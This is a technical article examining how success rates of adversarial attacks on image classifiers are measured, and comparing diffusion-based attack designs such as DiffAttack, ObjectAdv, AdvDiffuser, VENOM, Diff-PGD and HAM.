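An attack's success rate is the share of attacked pictures that a classifier labels wrongly, regardless of how the pictures look. If one attack smooths a dog's fur and another turns the dog into a brown smear, both count as successes if the classifier labels the pictures "cat". The rate can also include mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

### What the rate counts

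*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives the usual definition: the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number. Papers differ on which examples are successful. The simplest choice is to count every wrong label:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x'_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

Here $f(x'_i)$ is the classifier's label for attacked picture $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This equals 100% minus the accuracy, which is how Chen and colleagues define the success rate.

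The error rate includes photographs that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. Mixer-L labels 76.5% of the clean test photographs correctly, so an attack that returned every photograph unchanged would score 23.5% against it. The same attack would score 3.0% against ConvNeXt, which labels 97.0% correctly.

*SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on fooling classifiers of radar images, avoids this by counting only pictures $x_i$ that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack:

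$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x'_i) \neq y_i\right]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right]}$$

The error rate and the fooling rate can be far apart. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack lowers Mixer-L's accuracy from 76.5% to 42.2%, which gives an error rate of 57.8%. The fooling rate is at least 44.8%, the 34.3-point drop divided by the original 76.5%. It would be higher if some pictures went from wrong to right, but checking that requires the results for each picture.

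Counting every mislabelled picture as a success inflates the rates of weak attacks the most. PerC-AL, which limits visible colour differences, is an extreme case. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the other ten classifiers mislabel 10.6% of its pictures on average, but they also mislabel 9.8% of the clean photographs. Almost all of PerC-AL's apparent success therefore comes from errors the classifiers make without the attack.

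*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) describes a small test that handles this problem well. The attack had to trick a program that traces a picture's origin into giving a particular wrong answer. The program already gave that answer for 14 of the 64 pictures, so the researchers counted successes only among the other 50. They also calculated image quality separately for the 45 pictures on which an attack succeeded.

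*SCOOTER* defines an unrestricted adversarial example more strictly. The original picture must have only one correct label, and the classifier must have assigned it that label. People must give the attacked picture the same label as the original, while the classifier gives it a different one. People's average ratings of how modified the attacked pictures look must also stay within a set tolerance of their ratings for real pictures. The brown smear fails because people no longer see a dog. The dog with smooth fur keeps its label, but could still fail if people notice the change.

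Some papers on these attacks, such as *AdvDiff* (2023), state that a reasonably successful attack should also be imperceptible to humans. But their success rates are normally based only on the classifier's answer.

### Errors without an attack

Encoding and decoding a picture can change the label a classifier gives it, even if the classifier labelled the original correctly. Shaar and colleagues found that pictures they had only encoded and decoded fooled the classifiers 10.2% of the time.

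Chen, Cheng and colleagues don't report a plain reconstruction test, but one of their results gives a rough upper limit on the accuracy lost to reconstruction. With guidance towards a wrong class but no other edit to the latent, ResNet-50 labelled 85.2% of their pictures correctly and ViT-B 88.8%, compared with 92.7% and 93.7% for clean photographs. Reconstruction and guidance together therefore lowered accuracy by 7.5 and 4.9 percentage points, and reconstruction alone probably lowered it by less.

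The problem is much larger for pictures generated from noise. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of ImageNet classes and gave them to ResNet-50 without any attack. ResNet-50 recognised the intended class only 40% of the time, partly because some class names are ambiguous ("drake" can mean a duck or a person). They then kept only the 466 class names for which ResNet-50 had recognised a generated picture, and its accuracy rose to 72%, which still leaves a 28% error rate without any attack.

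Their results for four attacks, all aimed at ResNet-50, look different with that figure in mind.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE | 55.2% | 57.3% | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| AdvDiffuser | 31.4% | 41.1% | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| AdvDiff | 98.8% | 60.7% | 42.5% | 58.2% |
| VENOM | 99.2% | 50.4% | 35.0% | 50.8% |

If these rates count every wrong label, AdvDiffuser's success rate against ResNet-50 is only about 3 percentage points above the rate for unattacked pictures. AdvDiffuser also fooled the other three classifiers more often than the one it was attacking. This makes more sense if many of the pictures were hard to recognise than if the attack caused most of the errors. Choosing the class names by ResNet-50's answers may have added to the pattern by making the pictures easier for ResNet-50 than for the others.

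Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues call the high success rates of SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser misleading because so many of the images these attacks produced were invalid. They consider only the rates against ResNet-50 reliable unless someone removes the corrupted images by hand. Even those rates should be read alongside the 28% figure.

Defences can cause errors too. NRP tries to clean an attacked picture before it is classified. AdvDiffuser's success rate was 66.6% against NRP, about twice its rate against ResNet-50 without a defence. The cleaning may well have damaged the pictures further. Running NRP on unattacked pictures would show how many of the errors come from NRP.

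### Success rates after a quality filter

Zhao and colleagues, who designed ObjectAdv, argued that distorted pictures are unsuitable for testing attacks and tried to exclude them from the count by setting a minimum image quality. They attacked ResNet-50 and gave the same kind of results for five other classifiers (VGG-19, MobileNet-v2, ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B). For each classifier, they calculated the success rate with a PSNR above 22 decibels, with an FID below 45, and with no filter.

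The averages in this table cover all six classifiers, including ResNet-50. ObjectAdv-I is a faster version of ObjectAdv that attacks during a single denoising step.

| Attack | ResNet-50, PSNR > 22 | ResNet-50, FID < 45 | ResNet-50, no filter | Average, PSNR > 22 | Average, FID < 45 | Average, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 78.6% | 70.5% | 97.3% | 32.8% | 29.1% | 42.1% |
| NCF | 1.6% | 0.5% | 89.9% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 54.6% |
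| ACA | 12.5% | 80.2% | 90.0% | 7.7% | 49.9% | 63.9% |
| DiffAttack | 54.2% | 42.0% | 96.3% | 36.7% | 28.2% | 67.8% |
| DiffAttack with a mask | 71.7% | 52.5% | 92.1% | 35.8% | 25.7% | 45.9% |
| AdvDiff | 1.2% | 85.2% | 98.8% | 0.5% | 50.9% | 68.5% |
| VENOM | 23.2% | 48.3% | 98.7% | 17.1% | 30.1% | 58.7% |
| ObjectAdv | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 50.4% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| ObjectAdv-I | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 54.1% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

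Without a filter, ObjectAdv's average ranks only seventh of the nine attacks. With either filter, it ranks second, behind its own faster version. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the large gaps that the other attacks transfer well mainly because they distort the images.

The table shows that many successful images from the other attacks fall below the chosen quality standard, but not that they succeeded because of their low quality.

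### Why the denominator matters

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 pictures. Of these, 960 fool the classifier, 550 pass the quality filter, and 520 do both.

| | Fools the classifier | Does not fool it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the filter | 520 | 30 | 550 |
| Fails the filter | 440 | 10 | 450 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The joint success rate, the share of all pictures that pass and also fool the classifier, is 52%. The conditional success rate, the share of passing pictures that fool it, is 520/550, or 95%. The two are related by

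$$P(\text{fools and passes}) = P(\text{passes}) \times P(\text{fools} \mid \text{passes})$$

The success rate drops from 96% to 52% almost entirely because 450 pictures failed the filter. The pictures that passed fool the classifier nearly as often as the ones that failed.

Zhao and colleagues don't state which rate they used, but AdvDiff's 1.2% for ResNet-50 must be a joint rate, meaning a share of all the pictures. Without a filter, AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 with 98.8% of its pictures, so only 12 of the 1,000 failed to fool it. If 1.2% were the conditional rate, nearly all the passing pictures would have to be among those 12. But even one success among 12 pictures would give a rate of 8.3%.

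Of DiffAttack's pictures, 542 pass the PSNR filter and fool ResNet-50. Only 37 of its pictures failed to fool ResNet-50, so between 542 and 579 pass the filter in total. On VGG-19, 40.3% of DiffAttack's pictures pass the filter and fool the model, so an estimated 70% to 74% of those that pass also fool it. Among all DiffAttack's pictures, the rate is 75.6%.

The same calculation for the other attacks, averaged over the five classifiers other than ResNet-50, gives these ranges.

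| Attack | Share of pictures with PSNR > 22 | Success, passing pictures | Success, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 79–81% | 29–30% | 31% |
| DiffAttack | 54–58% | 57–61% | 62% |
| DiffAttack with a mask | 72–80% | 36–40% | 37% |
| VENOM | 23–25% | 65–69% | 51% |
| ACA | 13–23% | 30–54% | 59% |

DiffAttack's less distorted pictures lose at most about 5 points out of 62 in transfer rate, which suggests that distortion isn't the main reason the attack transfers. VENOM's passing pictures transfer better than the rest. ACA fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation better, since its passing pictures transfer less often even at the top of the range. AdvDiff also fits it better, but at most 24 of its pictures pass.

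These estimates assume that Zhao and colleagues applied one filter to one set of pictures and then tested those pictures on all six classifiers, but some of their results contradict this. At least 98.5% of ObjectAdv's pictures pass the PSNR filter, so the filter can lower its success rate on any classifier by at most 1.5 points, yet the rate on ViT-B falls by 6.7 points, from 36.8% to 30.1%. Similarly, the FID filter can remove at most 14.8% of AdvDiff's pictures but lowers its success rate on DeiT-B by 21.5 points. Zhao and colleagues must have used different pictures, filters or denominators for different classifiers, and they don't explain how. This makes both the estimates for DiffAttack and the conclusion that Zhao and colleagues drew from the same table uncertain.

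The unfiltered column also seems to include pictures that the classifiers already got wrong before the attack. For five of the six classifiers, DiffAttack's rate is exactly 100% minus the accuracy that Chen and colleagues published. Zhao and colleagues may have copied these figures, since a fresh run would probably have differed a little. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' run, for example, gave 94.3% on ResNet-50 instead of 96.3%.

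Under this way of counting, an attack that changed nothing would average 7.9% across the six classifiers. Its images would all pass the PSNR filter because they would be identical to the originals. It would rank above ACA (7.7%), NCF and AdvDiff.

### Filtering single pictures by FID

FID is calculated for a whole set of images, so it isn't clear how Zhao and colleagues used an FID below 45 to select individual ones. They can't have accepted or rejected each attack's whole set, because the filter lowers AdvDiff's success rate even though its set scores 43.2, which is within the limit. DiffAttack's set is over the limit at 62.6, but the attack still has a 42.0% success rate after filtering.

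One possibility is that they put single pictures into the formula. A single picture has no covariance, so if its features are $\phi$ and the reference set has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\phi - \mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$$

The first term measures how far the picture is from the average of the reference set, not from its own original. The second term is the same for every picture. A damaged picture could therefore pass if it looks typical, and an untouched photograph of an unusual object could fail.

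They may instead have searched for a subset of pictures with a joint FID below 45. The result would then depend on how they searched and on the size of the subset, since smaller sets get higher scores. Either way, the limit is hard to interpret without knowing the reference set. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the clean photographs score 57.8, so even unaltered images would exceed the limit with that reference set.

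The FID and PSNR filters also give sharply different results. AdvDiff's images hardly resemble the originals as measured by LPIPS, yet it keeps 85.2% under FID, compared with 1.2% under PSNR. DiffAttack's images stay far closer to the originals, but it keeps only 42.0% under FID.

### Whether PSNR is a fair test

PSNR is at least a score for single pictures, but a small change in the limit would change the joint success rate a great deal. DiffAttack's average is 22.7 decibels, close to the limit of 22. If its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.8 decibels, which is what Stability AI measured for reconstructions of everyday photographs, 57% of the pictures would pass at 22 decibels, 76% at 20 and 36% at 24.

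Some pictures would fail the filter even without an attack. Assuming the same bell curve, about 36% of the autoencoder's plain reconstructions would fall below 22 decibels if they averaged 23.4, as in Stability AI's test, and about 15% if they averaged 26.0, as in Shaar and colleagues' test. Photographs with a lot of fine texture, such as fur, probably fail most often. The filter may therefore select for smooth photographs as much as for gentle attacks. If smooth photographs are easier to attack, that could also explain why VENOM's passing pictures transfer better.

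PSNR penalises attacks that are allowed to change colours especially heavily. Making a whole photograph 21 grey levels brighter gives a PSNR of 21.7 decibels, so the picture fails even though every hair is still there. The earlier picture with smoothed fur passes easily, at 27.3 decibels. A newly synthesised picture will almost always fail, although it can be just as valid an unrestricted adversarial example as a recoloured one.

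The filter also suits ObjectAdv's design, which edits only the object and keeps the original latent elsewhere. If the object covers 30% of the picture and the rest has no error, the typical error on the object can reach 37 levels before the PSNR falls to 22. The limit is only 20 levels for an attack that spreads its changes evenly. Viewers benefit from an unchanged background, so some reward for it is fair. But the score doesn't measure whether the object, which usually contains fine detail such as fur, still looks right.

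Adding a mask to DiffAttack involves the same trade-off. The mask raises the filtered success rate on ResNet-50 from 54.2% to 71.7% because more images pass the filter. But the images transfer less well to other classifiers, and the filtered average over all six classifiers hardly changes, from 36.7% to 35.8%.

### What the VENOM paper claims

Zhao and colleagues cite the VENOM paper for the idea that diffusion-based attacks transfer well mainly because of visual distortion. In that paper, Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues do attribute the high transferability of other attacks to invalid pictures, but they use the term "NAEs", by which they mean pictures synthesised from noise.

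The VENOM paper says the opposite about edited photographs, which it calls UAEs. It states that "all UAEs are valid" and gives this as the reason their success rates are reliable. Zhao and colleagues tested edited photographs, so the VENOM paper gives their conclusion little support.

The VENOM paper is not entirely consistent, though. Its remark about invalid pictures directly follows a comparison with DiffAttack, which only edits photographs. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also tried an untargeted version of AdvDiff, which accepts any wrong label, on photographs. They left it out because it degraded the pictures so much that they considered them invalid. Distortion may therefore explain why some attacks on photographs transfer, but the researchers don't show that it explains why DiffAttack does.

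### Stronger attacks and worse pictures

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* states the common view that stronger changes usually raise the success rate but are easier to see. Some results for diffusion-based attacks fit this view. In Chen, Cheng and colleagues' comparison, APA-GC is the strongest surrogate-based attack, leaving 17.7% accuracy, and has the worst FID of the unrestricted attacks, at 72.0.

The other attacks in that comparison don't follow the pattern. APA-SG reduces accuracy to 28.0% and DiffAttack to 39.4%, yet their FID scores are almost equal (65.2 and 65.4). NCF is the weakest attack, reducing accuracy only to 58.4%, but it has the second-worst FID. Across the six unrestricted attacks that use a surrogate, the rank correlation between attack strength and worse FID is only about 0.14.

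Attack strength and worse FID are much more closely linked when only the surrogate changes. Across DiffAttack's nine surrogates, their rank correlation is about 0.85. ConvNeXt gives the strongest transfer, reducing the other classifiers' accuracy to 22.2%, but also the worst FID, at 73.3. However, a stronger attack doesn't always raise FID by much. Replacing Inception-v3 with ResNet-50 lowers the other classifiers' accuracy from 65.4% to 39.2%, while FID rises by only 0.3.

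The next table compares several ways to strengthen an attack. In the test with two surrogates, Chen and colleagues also removed the term that spreads the prompt's attention.

| Change | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack on VGG-19, structure controls removed | 38.2% → 25.5% | 63.9 → 96.2 |
| DiffAttack on VGG-19, ResNet-50 added as a second surrogate | 40.1% → 27.1% | 63.9 → 62.1 |
| DiffAttack, ConvNeXt instead of ResNet-50 as surrogate | 39.2% → 22.2% | 62.6 → 73.3 |
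| Latent-ZOsignSGD, limit on latent changes raised from 0.02 to 0.1 | 78.9% → 22.4% | 57.7 → 59.9 |

Removing the structure controls lowers accuracy by about 13 points and makes the images far worse by FID. Adding a second surrogate lowers accuracy by about as much but slightly improves FID, so a large gain in attack strength doesn't have to come from damaging the images.

Simple geometry helps explain this. Suppose the boundary between "dog" and "cat" is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the photograph. An edit of length $r$, at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest route, reaches the boundary when

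$$r \cos\theta \geq d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \geq \frac{d}{\cos\theta}$$

If $d = 1$, a well-aimed edit with $\cos\theta = 0.9$ needs a length of 1.1 to succeed, while a badly aimed one with $\cos\theta = 0.3$ needs a length of 3.3. An attacker can succeed by aiming better or by making larger edits, and larger edits are more likely to damage the picture.

A second surrogate probably helps the attack find a direction that fools the victim, because a direction that works on two classifiers is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Latent-ZOsignSGD finds better directions still because it uses the victim's output probabilities. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues raised its queries per step from 30 to 240, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 7.4%. FID stayed between 57.7 and 60.8 in all their tests of such settings.

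FID might not have detected some of the damage in these tests, but PSNR and LPIPS, which score individual pictures, also changed little when the attacks had more queries. Doubling the budget from 60 to 120 queries per step made Latent-ZOsignSGD much stronger, yet across the six attacks it changed PSNR by at most 0.09 decibels and LPIPS by at most 0.003.

Larger edits can raise the success rate while making the images less faithful. Chen and colleagues tested a version of DiffAttack that had to produce one chosen wrong label, and raised its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1. Success on VGG-19, the surrogate, rose from 61.4% to 99.8%, and average success on the other classifiers rose from 0.1% to 3.7%. FID worsened from 74.7 to 147.2. They say the improvement may mean less because the images are less faithful.

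In tests of pixel attacks on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found only weak correlations between the success rate and SSIM, PSNR or the size of the change. Raising the pixel limit from 2/255 to 32/255 increased one average success rate only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Because the rate was already high at the smallest limit and barely rose after that, readers also need to know how often the classifiers were wrong without an attack.

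*Almost for Free* (2026), which makes adversarial examples with simple image filters, compared transfer at fixed PSNR levels. Its success rates are percentages of the success rate on the surrogate, the classifier used to optimise the filter. A filter optimised on ResNet reached 93% on VGG at 20 decibels but only 50% at 30, where the distortion is smaller. A filter optimised on VGG transferred to ResNet about equally well at both levels (102% and 98%). The effect of distortion on transfer can therefore vary with the surrogate, even for one kind of attack.

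Damage could still cause some of the successes. A direct test would replace each adversarial edit with a random edit to the latent that damages the image equally, then measure how often classifiers mislabel the result. If the random edits caused errors almost as often, choosing the edits adversarially would add little to the success rate.

### Consequences for robustness tests

Researchers use attacks to estimate how often a classifier will fail on pictures that people can still recognise. Damaged pictures distort that estimate and can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacked pictures are unrecognisable. Classifier A gives the original label to 390 of the recognisable pictures and 10 of the unrecognisable ones. Classifier B does so for 370 of the recognisable pictures and 60 of the unrecognisable ones. B has the higher overall accuracy, 43% against 40%, but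 A is more accurate on the recognisable pictures, which are the only ones that still have a correct answer.

A filter that is too strict causes the opposite error, making classifiers look more robust than they are. After the PSNR filter, AdvDiff succeeds only 0.5% of the time on average, but this rate doesn't measure the classifiers' robustness because few of the images passed the filter.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues attacked four classifiers trained on adversarial examples as a defence. APA-GC left them with 16.5% accuracy, close to the 17.7% it left ordinary classifiers. APA-GC could have exposed a real weakness in training against pixel noise, or it could have distorted the pictures so much that the training couldn't help. Latent-ZOsignSGD left the same four classifiers with 9.6% accuracy, and its images had an FID of 59.2, only 1.4 above the clean photographs. The weakness therefore seems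 real, but APA-GC's success rate alone could not have shown that.

Damaged images could also harm a classifier trained on them. Chen and colleagues suggest adding diffusion-based adversarial examples to a classifier's training data to see whether it becomes more robust without losing accuracy on clean photographs. But if an attack has turned a dog into a brown smear, the label "dog" is wrong, and the classifier may learn to associate smears with dogs.

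### Figures to report together

Researchers can compare attacks more fairly by holding either success or quality fixed. In 2018, Song and colleagues held success nearly fixed by strengthening a pixel attack until it succeeded 86.0% of the time against one defended classifier, close to their own attack's 86.6%. They then asked people to pick the attacked picture from a pair. People were right 92.9% of the time for the pixel attack and 76.8% for Song and colleagues' attack, compared with 50% for guessing. *Almost for Free* holds quality fixed by making its comparison at a set PSNR.

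A single score that combines success and quality is less informative. *ARMOR++* (2026), a paper on attacking deepfake detectors, weights each success by the picture's SSIM:

$$\mathrm{wASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SSIM}(x_i, x'_i)\;\mathbb{1}\left[f(x'_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

Weighting each success by its SSIM avoids a sharp cutoff. If successful pictures have the same average SSIM as the rest, DiffAttack's rate on ResNet-50 in Zhao and colleagues' tests would fall from 96.3% to about 74%, and ACA's from 90.0% to about 46%. But an attack that always succeeds with an SSIM of 0.5 gets the same score as one that succeeds half the time with an SSIM of 1. The paper treats the score as a secondary measure and also reports the ordinary success rate and SSIM.

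For an attack on photographs, these figures together would let a reader separate the attack's success from errors and damage that have other causes:

1. The classifier's accuracy on the clean photographs and on the reconstruction baseline, at the same picture size.
2. The fooling rate among pictures that the classifier labelled correctly in both of those tests.
3. The share of attacked pictures to which people still give the original label, and the share that meet a stated standard of quality.
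4. The number of pictures that fool the classifier, the number that meet the standard and the number that do both, so that readers can calculate the joint and conditional rates.
5. Quality scores for successful and unsuccessful pictures separately, since an average over all of them can hide damage to the successful ones.
6. The joint and conditional rates at several quality limits, because one limit may happen to favour a particular attack.

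## Attack designs that keep more detail and what they give up

Most newer attacks try to prevent a specific kind of damage. Some confine the edit to part of the picture or weaken the push towards a wrong label. Others correct the latent during denoising, make the inversion exact, or adapt the diffusion model to the photograph. Their gains are hard to compare across papers because the scores depend heavily on the test. For example, DiffAttack's LPIPS distance with ResNet-50 as the surrogate is 0.137 in one paper and 0.237 in another.

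Most of these papers also test DiffAttack, so the next table uses it as a common baseline. Each row gives the scores of DiffAttack and the newer attack from the same test. HAM, the hierarchical attack of Wang and colleagues, edits the latent at every step. TRAIL (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the model to each photograph. The APA-GC row uses Chen, Cheng and colleagues' averages over nine surrogates, and the other rows use ResNet-50.

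| Attack | LPIPS, DiffAttack → newer attack | Other classifiers' error rate, DiffAttack → newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectAdv | 0.137 → 0.053 | 62.0% → 45.3% |
| VENOM, aimed at one wrong label | 0.140 → 0.140 | 60.8% → 33.0% |
| VENOM, any wrong label | 0.140 → 0.186 | 60.8% → 57.0% |
| HAM | 0.237 → 0.197 | 60.4% → 66.6% |
| IDATA | 0.137 → 0.133 | 60.9% → 62.7% |
| TRAIL | Not reported | 67.3% → 75.1% |
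| APA-GC | 0.143 → 0.220 | 60.6% → 82.3% |

The papers use different sets of classifiers, so only the two scores within a cell are comparable. ObjectAdv stays much closer to the photograph than DiffAttack but transfers less well, while APA-GC transfers better but strays further from the photograph. HAM and IDATA improve on both measures, though by smaller amounts.

### Editing only the object

Zhao and colleagues designed ObjectAdv to stop attacks from distorting the background. It finds the object with the cross-attention maps for the name of the correct class. The program scales each map from 0 to 1 and keeps the positions above 0.5 as a mask $M$. For a name of several words, such as "monarch butterfly", a position needs to pass for only one of them. The program then restores the original latent $z$ everywhere outside the mask:

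$$z^* \leftarrow M z^* + (1-M)\,z$$

Here $z^*$ is the attacked latent. The background should therefore suffer little beyond the ordinary reconstruction error.

Joining two latents in this way can leave a visible seam around the object. To soften the seam, the program widens the mask slightly and compares the self-attention maps of the original and attacked pictures there. It filters out fine differences, and the objective penalises the broad ones that remain near the edge.

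ObjectAdv also switches to a wrong class name late in denoising, when the outline should already be fixed. It uses ChatGPT-4 to choose a name close to the true one. Zhao and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in attacks on ResNet-50.

| Mask | Late prompt switch | Edge smoothing | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 99.7% | 42.27 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 99.5% | 39.56 |
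| Yes | No | Yes | 93.8% | 24.83 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 99.4% | 30.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 99.2% | 26.79 |

The mask lowers FID by 12.8 points and reduces success on the classifier under attack by only 0.3 points. Edge smoothing also reduces success very little. The prompt switch raises success by 5.4 points but also raises FID by 2 points.

The choice of mask matters too. A random mask gave 84.6% success and an FID of 34.50, while an outline from the segmentation program SAM did better on both, with 96.2% and 30.44. The attention mask may do better than a true outline because it selects the places that the diffusion model connects most strongly with the class name.

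ObjectAdv fools other classifiers less often than DiffAttack does, 45.3% of the time against 62.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute DiffAttack's lead to distortion. ObjectAdv does lead after their quality filters are applied, but the evidence for that explanation is mixed. Another possible reason is that classifiers also use the background, which DiffAttack can change and ObjectAdv can't.

ObjectAdv is weaker in some tests, but it did better than DiffAttack against three defences that clean or transform a picture before classifying it. Its average success rate against them was 53.8%, compared with 41.7% for DiffAttack.

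The mask has a drawback for fur because it puts the whole edit on the animal. Zhao and colleagues chose the object partly because it usually contains edges and complex texture, where changes are harder to notice. ObjectAdv's LPIPS of 0.053 is an average over the whole picture, so it could be low even if the coat is damaged. If the object covers 30% of the picture and accounts for all of the distance, the average over the object is about 0.18, higher than DiffAttack's 0.137 for a whole picture.

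### Protecting the object

AdvDiffuser uses a mask for the opposite purpose. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, protect the object and let the attack change the rest. Their mask comes from Grad-CAM, a method that shows which parts of a picture contributed most to a classifier's score for a class. At each denoising step, the program blends two versions of the picture:

$$x_{t-1} = m\,x^{\mathrm{obj}}_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\hat{x}_{t-1}$$

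The first version, $x^{\mathrm{obj}}$, is the original photograph with the right amount of noise for that step. The second, $\hat{x}$, is the denoised and attacked picture. The mask $m$ runs from 0 to 1, with high values on the object.

The program repeats the blend at each of 400 steps, so even a low mask value has a strong effect. With $m = 0.01$, the weight left on content that has never been blended with the photograph is $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%. The attack can redraw a region freely only where the mask is almost exactly zero.

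AdvDiffuser also keeps each change smaller than the noise at that step, and stops changing the image at that step once the classifier mislabels it. Its diffusion model works directly on pixels, so no autoencoder discards fine detail.

AdvDiffuser's published scores are very good. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero with an LPIPS of 0.03 and an SSIM of 0.99, compared with 0.27 and 0.73 for GA-PGD, a pixel attack in the same test. Against three classifiers trained to resist attacks, AdvDiffuser reduced accuracy to 0.6% or less, with an LPIPS of only 0.05.

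These scores seem to conflict with the VENOM paper, which judged nearly half of AdvDiffuser's pictures invalid. But that paper used its own version of AdvDiffuser, rebuilt on Stable Diffusion, and the pictures started from random noise, with no photograph to blend in.

AdvDiffuser's main drawback is that it needs the victim model's gradients, and Chen, Gao and colleagues report no transfer results in the main paper. The attack is also slow because it runs up to 25 iterations at each of the 400 steps.

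The protection also depends on the map. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and mark what the classifier used, which may be only part of the animal. If a classifier recognises a dog mainly by its face, the fur on its flank could count as background.

### Switching off the push

VENOM, the attack by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, addresses pictures that break down because the classifier's gradient pushes them too hard. It adds a small push after each denoising step instead of optimising one latent over many passes. The push $v$ combines the current gradient $g$ with earlier ones:

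$$v_t = \beta\,v_{t+1} + (1-\beta)\,g_t, \qquad z^*_{t-1} = z_{t-1} + s\,v_t$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, half of each push comes from earlier steps, which keeps the push from changing direction abruptly. The number $s$ sets how strong the push is.

The more important part is a switch that can turn the attack off during denoising. The program decodes the partly denoised picture and checks how the victim model labels it. If the model already gives the intended wrong label, the program stops pushing the picture toward that label, and the remaining steps can repair some of the damage. If denoising undoes the attack, the program starts pushing again. After two failed attempts, it leaves the push on, so the photographs hardest to attack are probably damaged the most.

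For pictures made from noise, the switch lowered FID from 32.5 to 14.5, measured against unattacked pictures from the same noise. The attack's success rate on ResNet-50 stayed above 99%, but its success rate against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise and then removes it, fell from about 50% to about 45%.

The gain is much less clear for edited photographs. VENOM has the same LPIPS as DiffAttack but transfers little more than half as well. A version of VENOM that accepts any wrong label transfers almost as well as DiffAttack, but its LPIPS is worse, at 0.186 against 0.140.

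Stopping early may explain the weak transfer. A picture that has only just crossed the victim's boundary between two labels may still be on the correct side of another classifier's. Continuing the attack would help fool the second classifier but would also change the picture more.

### Purifying inside a pixel limit

Another approach keeps the old limit on each pixel and uses diffusion only to make the change look natural. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, call their method Diff-PGD. It changes the photograph's pixels directly, but calculates the gradient from a purified copy $P(x)$, made by adding a little noise and denoising it:

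$$x \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\bigl[x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(P(x), y)\bigr]$$

The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every colour value within 16 levels of the original. Noise that purification would remove doesn't raise the loss, so the method favours changes that survive denoising. The published difference images show smoother changes that follow the objects in the picture, whereas an ordinary pixel attack leaves fine noise everywhere.

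The method produces a picture that stays within the pixel limit, then purifies it into a second picture that looks less noisy and more realistic. Purification changes the pixels again, so the second picture may exceed the limit.

Purification could also remove fur. Diff-PGD adds random noise, which carries no information about the photograph, whereas DiffAttack's inversion stores some of that information in the noisy latent. In the main tests, Diff-PGD noises the picture through 3 of 50 steps. On the diffusion model's standard schedule, that noise is typically about 20 grey levels, close to the contrast of the fur in the earlier SSIM example. The general direction of the hair is still detectable, but the network may have to fill in some individual hairs without enough information from the photograph.

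The evidence on image quality is limited. Xue, Araujo and colleagues showed 87 people ten sets of pictures, each containing an untouched photograph, a version altered by an ordinary pixel attack and a Diff-PGD version. Participants marked every picture that looked realistic, and they marked the Diff-PGD versions more often than the pixel-attack versions. The study included no purified picture without an attack for comparison, and the paper reports neither LPIPS nor FID.

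Diff-PGD's pictures also withstand purification better. After purification, 72% of them still fooled ResNet-50, compared with 35% for the ordinary pixel attack. The drawback is that the full method needs about 20 gigabytes of memory. A shortcut like ACA's, which replaces the denoising derivative with a constant, cuts this to about 4 gigabytes and barely lowers the success rate.

Li, He and colleagues (2024) went further in *AdvAD*, which uses diffusion's step-by-step formulas without a trained denoising network, so no image generator redraws details such as a dog's coat. The classifier's gradient guides the process instead. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as highly imperceptible but poor at transferring to other classifiers. One would expect this of very small changes fitted to a single classifier. They don't include AdvAD in their tests, so the size of the trade-off relative to ObjectAdv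 is unclear.

### Correcting the latent at every step

HAM tries to prevent the drift that can distort an object after an edit. Wang and colleagues push the latent at each step and then restore its usual statistics. For each channel of the latent, the program applies

$$\hat z_t \leftarrow \mu(z^*_t) + \sigma(z^*_t)\,\frac{\hat z_t - \mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the attacked latent, $z^*_t$ is now the unedited latent at the same step, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation. Suppose the unedited channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attack shifts these to 0.2 and 1.1. The program subtracts 0.2 and divides by 1.1. The pattern of the edit survives, but the network receives numbers in the range it was trained on.

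The program also removes the part of the gradient that points along the predicted noise, so that the push doesn't interfere with denoising. It makes the pushes smaller as the noise level falls, because the network has little chance to blend in an edit to a nearly clean latent.

Wang and colleagues tested HAM with four surrogates. Compared with DiffAttack, it improved LPIPS by 6.8% to 16.7% and transferred better with all four. HAM took 21.6 seconds per picture, while DiffAttack took 29.9.

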